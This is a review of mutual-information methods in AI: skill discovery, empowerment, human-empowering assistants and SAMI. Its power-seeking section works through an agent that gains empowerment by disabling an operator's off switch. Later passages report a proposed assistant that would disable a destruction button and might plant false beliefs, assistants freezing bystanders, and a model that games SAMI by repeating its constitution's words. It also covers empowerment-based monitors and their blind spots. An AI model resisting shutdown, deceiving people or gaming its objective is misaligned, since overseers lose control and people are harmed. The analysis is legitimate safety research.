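In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the structure comes from competition. Simulated robots learn to play sumo, fencing, air hockey and boxing against earlier versions of themselves. One policy chooses among five or six skills every ten time steps, and another turns the chosen skill into movements. The second policy is rewarded for succeeding in the game and, with a much smaller weight, for making the skill easy to identify from the robot's own body.

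The boxing robot learned to walk, punch and guard. To measure variety, Rho and colleagues had an AI model describe videos of each skill, then compared the descriptions. They gave no credit for behaviour without a clear meaning. The skills scored about twice as high as those of the best baseline on Ant and the humanoid, and 28% higher on a robot arm. Five people, two of them authors, also steered the robots with one button per skill. They succeeded in at least 84% of attempts at mazes and a pushing task that had not been part of the training.

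An appendix to the paper asks what mutual information contributed to five such systems, and finds that something else shaped the behaviours in each:

| System | What shapes the behaviours |
|---|---|
| DIAYN | A bonus for random actions |
| ASE | Imitation of recorded human motion |
| RGSD | Reference motions that organise the space of codes |
| SDAX | Task rewards for leaping, climbing and crossing obstacles |
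| Game-guided discovery | Winning against earlier versions of itself |

On this account, mutual information mainly assigns behaviours to codes. Without it, a boxing robot might learn to punch and guard but have no separate code for each. The game gives the robot its reason to prefer a punch to any other recognisable movement. This fits the failures of DIAYN and the success of METRA, where the limit on φ creates the preference for distance. But the account is based on how the systems are designed, and the appendix reports no tests of them without the mutual-information reward.

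*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* tests SRSD, a method that gives separate rewards for exploring, for making skills distinguishable, and for behaviour that people would label as relevant, such as running. The rewards for distinguishable skills and for relevance each brought a statistically significant improvement, even alongside the other two. The benefit of the exploration reward varied more between tasks.

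These tests favored the relevance reward, because the experimenters evaluated the skills on the same tasks they had used as the relevant categories. Also, most of the labels were simulated. In a small trial on a two-dimensional navigation task, the authors gave 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes. Their labels differed from the simulated ones 30% of the time, but the agent learned similar skills.

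## Empowerment: rewarding an agent's influence over its future

Empowerment scores an agent's situation by how much its actions could change what it later senses, whereas skill discovery rewards behaviour that an observer can recognise. An agent that maximises empowerment tries to keep its options open. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general substitute for hand-made goals. They suggested that sugar helps a bacterium, social status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person because each brings more options.

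### Counting reachable states

The definition is

empowerment = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ; S),

where A₁…Aₙ is a sequence of n actions that the agent fixes in advance, and S is its sensor reading after the last one. The maximum is over every way of choosing sequences at random. Empowerment is therefore a channel capacity, the most information that a sender can get through a channel. The agent is both sender and receiver, and the environment is the channel. The result depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does.

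In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to a single reading, so H(S|A₁…Aₙ) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). H(S) is largest when all reachable readings are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable readings. A robot that can reach any of 4 cells has 2 bits of empowerment, and one that can reach any of 16 has 4 bits.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), an introduction to the subject, describes a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put, which gives 3,125 sequences of five actions. Sequences that end in the same cell count only once. On a large open floor the agent can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. In a corner it is 4.39 bits (21 cells), and at the end of a corridor it is 2.58 bits (6 cells). An agent that maximises empowerment therefore moves out of dead ends into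 open space.

### How noise lowers empowerment

Suppose the robot with four cells reaches the one it aims for 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Its best strategy is still to aim for all four equally often, so H(S) is still 2 bits. But knowing where it aimed leaves 1.36 bits of uncertainty about where it ends up, so its empowerment falls to 0.64 bits. If it is equally likely to end up in any cell wherever it aims, its empowerment is zero, even though it can still reach all four.

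When some actions are noisier than others, it is harder to find the action probabilities that maximize mutual information. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds them by repeated adjustment. The robot from the start of this reference either stays in the left room or wanders into one of two rooms at random. If it chooses each action half the time, the mutual information is 0.311 bits. The algorithm then calculates the KL divergence between each action's distribution of results and the average distribution. This is 0.415 bits for staying and 0.208 bits for wandering, so the algorithm shifts probability towards staying. Eventually, the robot wanders 40% of the time and both divergences are 0.322 bits, which is the robot's empowerment.

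Other agents can also add noise. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* found that interacting with an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict lowers empowerment. Agents that maximised their own empowerment therefore learned to avoid collisions with others.

### A harmless dial and a life-saving switch

Empowerment does not depend on the value of the outcomes an agent can control, so a dial with 16 harmless positions gives an agent 4 bits of empowerment, while a switch that decides whether a patient lives gives it 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged this with the example of an animal that lives in darkness but can produce a flash and see it. Evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not they were useful.

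Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved that useless options can score higher on empowerment than useful ones, by any margin. In one example, a person has three steps to use either seven on–off switches that affect nothing else or a system that can fulfil any one of four goals. If empowerment counts whole histories, the switches score 9 bits and the system scores 3.70. If it counts only final states, as in the original definition, the switches score 6 bits and the system scores 2.32.

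The mismatch is usually smaller when every outcome is a possible goal and none are worthless, like the dial's positions. In 50,000 randomly generated situations of this kind, the ranking by empowerment had an average correlation of 0.58 with a ranking by how reliably the person could reach the goals.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, add that empowerment doesn't account for bounded rationality. For example, a keypad that opens a door adds as much empowerment for someone who doesn't know the code as for someone who does, because the maximum includes the correct key sequence whether or not the person knows it.

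### Effective empowerment

Many recent methods leave out the maximisation and measure mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows. This is effective empowerment. For a robot that can reliably reach any of 16 cells, empowerment is always 4 bits, but effective empowerment depends on its habits:

| How the robot chooses its destination | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| All 16 cells equally often | 4 |
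| One cell 90% of the time, the others equally often | 0.86 |
| Always the same cell | 0 |

An agent rewarded for empowerment can go to a place with many options and then stand still, but one rewarded for effective empowerment has to keep varying its actions and loses reward if it settles on the best one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call maximising this kind of information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities", because maximising the information requires randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to remove. An agent that always acts the same way for a given goal can still score above zero if its goal changes between runs. With N equally likely goals, its actions in a run can convey at most log₂ N bits.

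Even specialists can confuse empowerment with effective empowerment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) define effective empowerment under the agent's policy. But in their example, two agents are in locked rooms, and they say the agent with a key has more effective empowerment even if it chooses not to leave. That is true of empowerment, but a key the agent never uses adds nothing to its effective empowerment.

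### Approximations and their errors

Exact calculation is practical only in small worlds. With five actions, there are already 9.8 million sequences of ten steps. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains that in continuous worlds the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm also has to estimate the divergences by sampling, which is too slow for a robot to use as it moves. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) lists several methods that need less computation, such as keeping only the most useful sequences or treating the environment as a linear system with Gaussian noise. Leaving out sequences can only lower the result, while a linear model can make it too high or too low.

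**Variational bounds.** In 2015 Mohamed and Rezende applied the Barber–Agakov bound to empowerment. One network proposes action sequences, and another predicts from the starting and final states which sequence the agent carried out. The bound is too low if the predictions are poor or the proposals miss useful sequences, and these errors can change which state scores highest. Suppose a new area has 16 reachable cells, but the prediction network gives the true action a probability of only one half. The bound is then 3 bits, so the agent would prefer a familiar area with 12 cells, where accurate predictions give 3.58 bits.

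**Random rollouts.** Yang and colleagues simulate many short runs and estimate effective empowerment from the results. Random runs used to estimate empowerment itself can miss states that are hard to reach. On the open floor, only one of the 3,125 sequences ends five cells to the east, so 100 random runs have a 97% chance of missing that cell. Noise can instead make the estimate too high. If an agent presses each of four buttons once while a screen shows random static, a different picture follows each press. Counting the different pictures gives 2 bits even if the buttons do nothing.

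**Contrastive estimates.** Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA for agents that read and write text. It trains two critics with InfoNCE. One scores how well a later observation fits the current one, and the other scores how well it fits the current observation and action together. The average difference between the scores estimates

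I(A; S*|S) = E[log p(s*|s,a) / p(s*|s)],

where s* is a state a random number of steps later.

Each score contains the unknown factor that InfoNCE leaves in a critic, and the two factors need not cancel. Song and colleagues write that both factors vanish at the optimum as the number of candidates grows, but InfoNCE does not determine them for any number of candidates. The errors were modest in small text games where Song and colleagues could calculate the true values, with a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 between true and estimated values across states.

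### Horizon and state description

Even an exact empowerment value depends on the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the designer chooses to consider. Suppose an agent can enter either a room with 8 cells, all within one step, or a long corridor that leads to a hall with 100 cells. With three steps, it can reach all 8 cells in the room (3 bits) but only 4 in the corridor (2 bits). With enough steps to reach every part of the hall, the corridor offers more than 6.6 bits. A longer horizon can also lower empowerment if noise builds up and hides the effects of early actions.

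The designer also chooses what the sensor records. Klyubin and colleagues point out that turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if the sensor records only the page, but different results if it also records the hands. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the choice of sensor determines which parts of the state the agent tries to control. The method also adds noise to the sensor, because the capacity could otherwise be infinite in a continuous world. The amount of noise determines how small a difference between sensor readings can be and still count toward the capacity.

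The wording of a state can also affect empowerment estimates for language agents. Song and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the states of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. EELMA's mean estimate fell from 0.22 to 0.03 bits, while the value calculated from the original states was 0.30 bits. This drop is hard to reconcile with their claim that EELMA is robust to rewording, which they base on a separate comparison with an average error of only 0.13 bits. In a simpler grid game, rewording hardly changed the mean estimate.

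### Empowerment and power-seeking

Some arguments about AI risk hold that agents with many different goals would all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. The best-known formal version is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. As Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains, they define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

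where R is a reward function drawn at random, V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy for R can collect from s, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Power is therefore an average over possible goals, whereas empowerment involves no goals at all.

The two quantities can rank situations differently. In the table, the agent chooses once and stays in the resulting state. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

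| Available outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | Turner and colleagues' power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2, both reliable | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4, each reached 70% of the time when the agent aims for it | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 4, all reliable | 2 | 0.80 |
| 16, all reliable | 4 | 0.94 |

An agent that can reach four outcomes unreliably has more power but less empowerment than one that can reach two reliably. Power also levels off as the number of options grows, while empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of reliable outcomes doubles.

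The theorems state that for most reward functions, in the sense of most ways of reassigning rewards among states, a state with more options has at least as much power. Under further conditions, moving to it is also more often optimal. Shutdown leaves only one state, so most of these reward functions favour avoiding it. Thorstad makes three objections to using this result as evidence that AI will disempower humanity:

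- Avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking control over people. An agent could want to be in a better position to save whales.
- If designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent could never leave, the same theorems would favour going there. If a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is no better than shutdown, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.
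- Reassigning an agent's rewards does not show what the agent is likely to want. Someone who values helping an old lady and abhors robbing her was not merely lucky to avoid the reverse values, and training can shape an agent's values in a similar way.

The third objection does not help with an agent told to maximise its own empowerment, because control is then its goal. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death and call the resulting "death aversion" natural. Suppose an agent can reach 16 states, but whatever it does, an operator switches it off half the time before it gets there. Its empowerment is 2 bits instead of 4, so it gains 2 bits by disabling the switch. Unpredictable people also reduce its empowerment. In the simulations, agents responded by keeping their distance, but a more capable agent could instead raise its empowerment by restricting what people do.

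Thorstad's other objections still limit what we can conclude from this. An empowerment maximiser would enter Dreamland if Dreamland offered more distinguishable states within the agent's horizon than the outside world did. And an agent that looks five steps ahead in a maze has no reason to take over anything outside the maze. Thorstad distinguishes seeking some power from seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. Rewarding empowerment guarantees an incentive to seek some power, but whether it leads the agent to seek that much depends on the agent's abilities, its horizon, what it can sense and its other rewards.

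### Measuring language-model agents

Song and colleagues used effective empowerment to measure agents, not to train them. They suggested it could indicate general ability without hand-written tasks. The supporting theory gives a lower bound on average reward in terms of effective empowerment, but it assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states and that the agent tends to choose higher-reward actions.

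In the text games, changes that improved performance usually raised the estimate too. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered the estimate from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

They then tested four models on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. In three of its four domains, estimated empowerment had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with discounted reward, which gives less credit for successes that take more steps. The fourth domain, Shopping, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices rather than reaching pages. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was 0.39, which could easily be due to chance with so few points. Simple measures of variety, such as the number of different states visited, did worse, with correlations of at most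 0.16.

Empowerment was a poorer guide to how often the models succeeded. These are the results for three of the models on a copy of Reddit:

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Discounted reward | Estimated effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7 | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2 | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17.1 | 0.032 | 0.39 |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest estimated empowerment, though the gap between it and GPT-4o-mini was within the estimator's variation between training runs. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did poorly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high estimated empowerment. In 41% of its runs, it left the test site for outside pages, often the real Reddit, which added to the variety of states it reached.

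A customer-service benchmark showed the problem more clearly. On airline tasks, larger Qwen models had both higher empowerment and higher reward. On retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, smaller models had higher empowerment. They invented many different invalid commands and received many different error messages. Because their actions did influence what they saw next, the failure was in empowerment itself as well as in the estimator. These results support using empowerment to compare agents that already do the task reasonably well, but not to replace measuring success.

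Song and colleagues also propose using empowerment to detect when an agent gains more access than its designers intended. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find and enter a password. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.154 bits for entering a valid password and −0.112 bits for an invalid one. The true value for an action cannot be negative, so the second average is too low by at least 0.112 bits, which is over 40% of the difference between the two. The unknown factor in the contrastive estimate can vary with the observation and the action, so it may have produced part of that difference.

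A monitor based on exact effective empowerment would also miss actions that an agent always takes in a given state, because it compares what follows an action with what usually follows from the same state. If an agent entered the correct password every time it reached the login page, the two would be identical and the action would score zero.

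## Empowering people: helpers, bystanders and stand-in measures

Designers can train an assistant to increase a person's empowerment instead of its own. The assistant doesn't have to know what the person wants, because more influence over the future helps with most goals. But it needs an estimate of the person's influence, and in practice researchers have used stand-in measures that are easier to calculate.

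### Helping without guessing the goal

Most assistants of this kind infer a person's goal from their behaviour and then help them reach it. This goes wrong if the list of possible goals is very long or omits the right one. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens that instead. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C.

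They tested the idea in a gridworld where a simulated person heads for a goal and an assistant can move blocks that are too heavy for the person. These are the results when four blocks surrounded the person:

| Assistant | Goal reached (%) | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100 | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 55 | 3.3 |
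| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50 | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100 | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal, because the person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure but took longer, so goal inference is the better choice when the goals are few and known.

Calculating empowerment was too slow for a test with real people, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random runs from each state and rewarded the variance of the end points. Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. Two end points ten metres apart have a variance of 25 and give 1 bit of empowerment, while eight end points spaced a metre apart have a variance of 5.25 and give 3 bits. Random gusts of wind would also raise the variance while lowering empowerment.

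Twenty people then flew a simulated lunar lander with a copilot that could not see the landing site. All the copilots received a reward for landing at the site, and some also got a small variance bonus. People landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, because the bonus taught the copilot to steady the craft. But when Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Hovering keeps more positions within reach than landing does, so the bonus works against a pilot who wants to land.

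### Learning to estimate a person's influence

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces random runs with a learned estimate of effective empowerment. It rewards the assistant for the mutual information between the person's current action and the state a random number of steps later. As in EELMA, the method for language agents, the estimate is the difference between the scores of two critics, only one of which is given the person's action.

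They train each critic with InfoNCE in both directions, so it must match situations to futures and futures to situations. If the critics are optimal, this leaves only an unknown constant in each score, instead of a factor that varies with the situation.

On AvE's gridworld task, the two methods performed about equally well with two blocks. With more blocks, the variance method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested three kitchens in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The table shows average rewards.

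| Kitchen | Learned estimate | Reward inference | Variance (AvE) | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The learned estimate did best in all three, but the other methods were weak baselines, since the random assistant matched or beat them almost everywhere. The test also involved no real people, because the cook was a program trained to imitate human play.

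Myers and colleagues support the objective with a theorem. For a long enough horizon,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (the person's average reward),

where β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. Like the theory behind EELMA, the theorem assumes evenly spread rewards, which is rarely true of people. It also gives only a minimum. Raising effective empowerment raises this minimum, but the actual reward can still fall if it was well above the minimum to begin with.

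### Empower: write the predictable part, then stop

Effective empowerment is highest at junctions, where a person's next action is hard to predict and changes what follows. Someone who takes each of four corridors equally often has 2 bits of influence at the junction. Walking down the chosen corridor adds nothing, because the person just keeps going. An assistant can therefore raise the total by getting the person to the next junction sooner.

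Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this idea to programming. Their method, Empower, trains a language model to complete code up to the next decision:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate q, the probability of the text after the cut, given only the code before it.
3. Keep the longest continuation for which −log₂ q is below a threshold η.
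4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

With η = 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above 80%. Suppose the next four tokens, or pieces of text, have probabilities of 99%, 97%, 95% and 60%. The combined probability is 91% for the first three tokens and 55% for all four, so the continuation ends after the third. The method needs no human ratings.

Ellis and colleagues tested it on 554 programming problems. A larger language model simulated the programmer, who could accept or reject each suggestion and then add code. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test. SFT-20 is an assistant fine-tuned to write the next 20 tokens, whatever they are.

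| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Untrained (%) | SFT-20 (%) | Empower (%) | Gain over SFT-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 16.7 | 21.8 | 31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 9.7 | 28.2 | 191 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 16.1 | 14.5 | 24.9 | 72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 9.2 | 8.6 | 17.8 | 107 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 7.0 | 17.6 | 151 |
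| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 8.6 | 8.8 | 17.0 | 93 |

Ellis and colleagues report an average gain of 192% for Empower over a fine-tuned baseline, SFT-20. In their detailed results, only one pairing comes close to this figure, and the six gains over SFT-20 average 107%. SFT-20 was a weak baseline, since it did worse than the untrained assistant in all three pairings with the Llama programmer. But Empower beat the untrained assistant in every pairing too.

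The advantage doesn't come only from shorter suggestions. When Ellis and colleagues limited the untrained Llama assistant to ten tokens, the Llama programmer accepted more of its suggestions than of Empower's (54% compared with 32%) but solved only 15.6% of the problems.

In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use Empower than an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and they deleted less of the text they accepted from Empower. But Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, so each person accepted about 17 from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long. People may have preferred it because it interrupted them less, whether or not it stopped at the right places.

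### Whether unpredictable text marks an important decision

The link between Empower and effective empowerment is an upper bound:

I(next token; future text | code so far) ≤ H(next token | code so far).

If the next token is easy to predict, the programmer has little influence by writing it, so the assistant may as well write it. Ellis and colleagues estimate the next token's entropy by using a language model in place of the programmer and taking the surprisal of the one token the programmer actually wrote.

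The bound does not work in the other direction, because a token can be hard to predict and still have little effect on what follows. Even computing effective empowerment exactly would not solve this problem. If the future text includes the token itself, as a saved program does, the mutual information equals the entropy, and effective empowerment measures only how unpredictable the person's typing is. Choosing among four equally likely names for a variable then counts as 2 bits of empowerment, even though the program works the same with any of them.

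Predictable text can also contain an important decision. Suppose a programmer writes "<" at some point in the code 90% of the time and "<=" the other 10%. The common choice has a surprise of only 0.15 bits, so Empower can include it in a suggestion, even though the wrong choice could break the program.

The threshold itself creates two further mismatches:

- **Surprise accumulates.** At η = 0.32, a run of tokens that are each 98% likely ends after ten, even if there is no decision to make. For the user study, Ellis and colleagues raised η to 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as 1 in 16.
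- **The model doesn't see the task.** If the problem statement sets a limit of 200, that number may be unpredictable from the code alone, but the programmer has no choice about it.

Empower's results are therefore good evidence for stopping when a model becomes unsure of what comes next, but weaker evidence that the assistant leaves people the decisions that matter to them.

### Bystanders in Disempower-Grid

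Helping one person can also reduce another's influence. Yang and colleagues measure this as

bystander disempowerment = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant),

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over a run with later steps counting for less. The reference assistant acts at random. A positive result means that the trained assistant disempowers the bystander.

Yang and colleagues' test suite, Disempower-Grid, places a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which moves once they reach it. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each level of assistant ability. They trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it.

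The program estimates empowerment three steps ahead by trying each possible first move, letting everyone move at random for the other two steps, and calculating the mutual information between the first move and the final position. This estimate is only a stand-in for effective empowerment, because in the same state a bystander who always heads for one goal gets the same score as one who wanders.

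The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment (%) | Goal inference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

Empowerment did less harm in every row, but only the last two differences are statistically significant. A loss of any size counts as disempowerment, so an assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50%. By that standard, the two most capable empowerment assistants usually left the bystander with more influence than a random assistant did.

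Yang and colleagues watched runs from the worst layouts to see how the harm arose:

- **Pushing only.** The assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal itself. This happened under empowerment but not under goal inference.
- **Pushing and pulling.** The assistant arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way.
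- **Moving any box.** The bystander started out trapped in a corner. The assistant left the box in place because the user's goal never appeared there. Goal inference did more harm here, since an empowerment assistant has some reason to open up the corner for the user.
- **Freezing.** The assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

One untested explanation for why goal inference leads to freezing is that the assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise, while the empowerment estimate already assumes that the bystander moves at random. The low rate of 27% may therefore depend on the estimator. Unpredictable neighbours reduce a person's true empowerment, so a more exact estimate could also reward freezing those neighbours.

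Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 other layouts, in which people had to collect a key before entering their goal. The original empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But it also significantly reduced the user's reward, and the sum doesn't help a designer decide how much of the user's success to give up.

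### A measure based on goals

For assistants that affect many people, Heitzig and Potham propose replacing channel capacity with an objective that has several levels. They argue that channel capacity does not account for goals or for people's limited ability to use their options, and does not combine the power of several people.

The first is C(g), the probability that a person will attain a goal g, with a discount for delay. It relies on a model of how the person would actually behave in pursuit of g, so a locked door with a keypad adds little for someone who doesn't know the code. The person's individual power is

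I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

summed over all the goals the person might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Two certain goals then give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits.

The power of a group is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

summed over people, where ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least power. If ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a group power of 1 bit. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, it is −0.09. Even unlimited power for the first person would raise it only to 0. A similar formula combines P over time and across uncertain outcomes. The assistant favours actions with high scores but does not always choose the highest, in case the measure is wrong.

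This corrects some of empowerment's faults, but the result depends on the goals the designer lists. If every position of the harmless dial counts as a goal, the dial still scores higher than the switch that decides whether a patient lives. The measure works better for the switch if the patient is among the people whose power is measured, because death would take away the patient's own power.

Heitzig and Potham derive several likely behaviours for the assistant. It would sometimes ask for confirmation in case an order was a mistake. In one example, where people err 10% of the time, it would ask once and then obey. It would also commit in advance to certain responses so that people could plan around them.

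Other predictions are less reassuring. The assistant would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose power without its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if accurate ones would make their goals harder to reach.

These predictions come from simple theoretical models. An earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), included a learning experiment in a gridworld. Both versions call for tests with real people and independent attempts to make the system fail, but neither kind of test has been done for either version.

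### When options are a burden or unwanted

Empowerment rises with every extra reliable option, but people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. Heitzig and Potham model a person who picks the intended option from a menu of k with probability e^b / (e^b + k − 1), where b measures how reliably the person chooses. Their measure of individual power is then highest at

k = (e^b − 1) / (ζ − 1).

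The table uses b = 2 and ζ = 2 and ignores the discount for delay.

| Options | Empowerment (bits) | Chance of picking the intended option (%) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 88 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 60 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 33 | 0.80 |

The new measure stops the menu from growing without limit, but the recommended menu has six options, and the person would pick the wrong one 40% of the time. With more reliable choosers, the recommended menu grows until they too make mistakes almost half the time. A designer can reduce these mistakes by raising ζ, which shortens the menu. The measure also leaves out the time and effort of choosing.

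People may also want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's empowerment might obstruct them, just as the lunar copilot kept its pilot from landing. A measure based on goals partly avoids this, because an assistant that always obstructed parents would put one of their possible goals out of reach. But it would still count the lost holidays as a loss of power.

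*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. This definition does not count options. Letting someone else decide is not disempowering in itself, and neither is losing the ability to navigate by the stars once you have GPS. A person can also keep every option and still be disempowered, for example by sending an AI-written message that misrepresents their views.

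In a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. The preference for Empower in the programming study is therefore weak evidence that Empower left people more in control.

Even an assistant that only gives advice can gradually reduce a person's control. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes someone who stops checking driving directions because they are usually right, and a year later cannot find the way alone. In Oberman's model, the share of behaviour that follows advice grows when the assistant encourages reliance and fades when it does not. If each exchange shifts 10% of the person's independent behaviour to following advice,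 while 5% of existing reliance fades, the person eventually follows advice two-thirds of the time.

Oberman measures the loss by what people can still guarantee for themselves, whatever the adviser says. A fall in empowerment would not show how much less they can achieve than before. An assistant rewarded for approval may benefit from encouraging reliance, depending on how long the relationship lasts. In one example, encouraging reliance is part of its best strategy when sessions last 16 exchanges, but not when they last 15.

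## Tying language models to principles, preferences and strategies

People often steer a language model with written principles such as "be brief", but a model trained only to predict text follows them unreliably. One remedy is to train the model to increase the mutual information between the principle and its response. The principle then works like the skill code in DIAYN, except that the principle has a meaning, which mutual information doesn't measure.

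### SAMI's contrast between constitutions

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, introduced a method of this kind called SAMI. It needs no preference labels or model answers. It raises I(Y;C|X), the information that a response Y gives about a constitution C, or short list of principles, when the query X is known:

1. A language model writes principles and their opposites. For summaries, one pair is "brief" and "lengthy", and another is "thorough" and "incomplete". Taking one from each pair gives four possible constitutions.
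2. For each query, draw two constitutions, and have the model that is being trained respond under each.
3. Calculate the probability of each response under each constitution, which gives a two-by-two table.
4. Adjust the model so that each response is most probable under its own constitution, and each constitution favours its own response.
5. Use the improved model to generate new responses, then train the original model again on those. Do this for three rounds.

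Step 4 applies InfoNCE in both directions. A language model already outputs the probabilities that InfoNCE needs, so SAMI doesn't have to learn a separate critic. The comparison between responses is less sound because its derivation assumes that the sampled responses are equally probable overall, which is rarely true of texts of different lengths.

GPT-4 judged which of two responses better followed the desirable principles. The table gives SAMI's win rates after three rounds.

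| Task and model | Author of the principles | Against the untrained model (%) | Against Mistral-7B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue, Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 66 | 54 |
| Harmless dialogue, Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 77 | 57 |
| Summaries, Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71 | 47 |
| Summaries, Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63 | 65 |

SAMI also worked with a larger model, Llama-3-70B, and more varied principles, such as writing like a pirate or using only emojis. When the model reasoned about the principles before responding, it won 68% of comparisons on the training principles and 67% on five new ones.

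The mutual-information estimate was a poor guide to these improvements. For harmless queries, it was already 1.91 before training, presumably in bits, which is close to the 2-bit maximum for four constitutions. The trained model still won 77% of comparisons on those queries.

One published example suggests how a model can raise the estimate without becoming more useful. The constitution called for "detailed and insightful" responses. The trained model introduced its pumpkin pie recipe as a "detailed and insightful recipe", then gave much the same instructions as the untrained model. Repeating the constitution's words makes the constitution easy to identify from the response, regardless of the recipe's quality.

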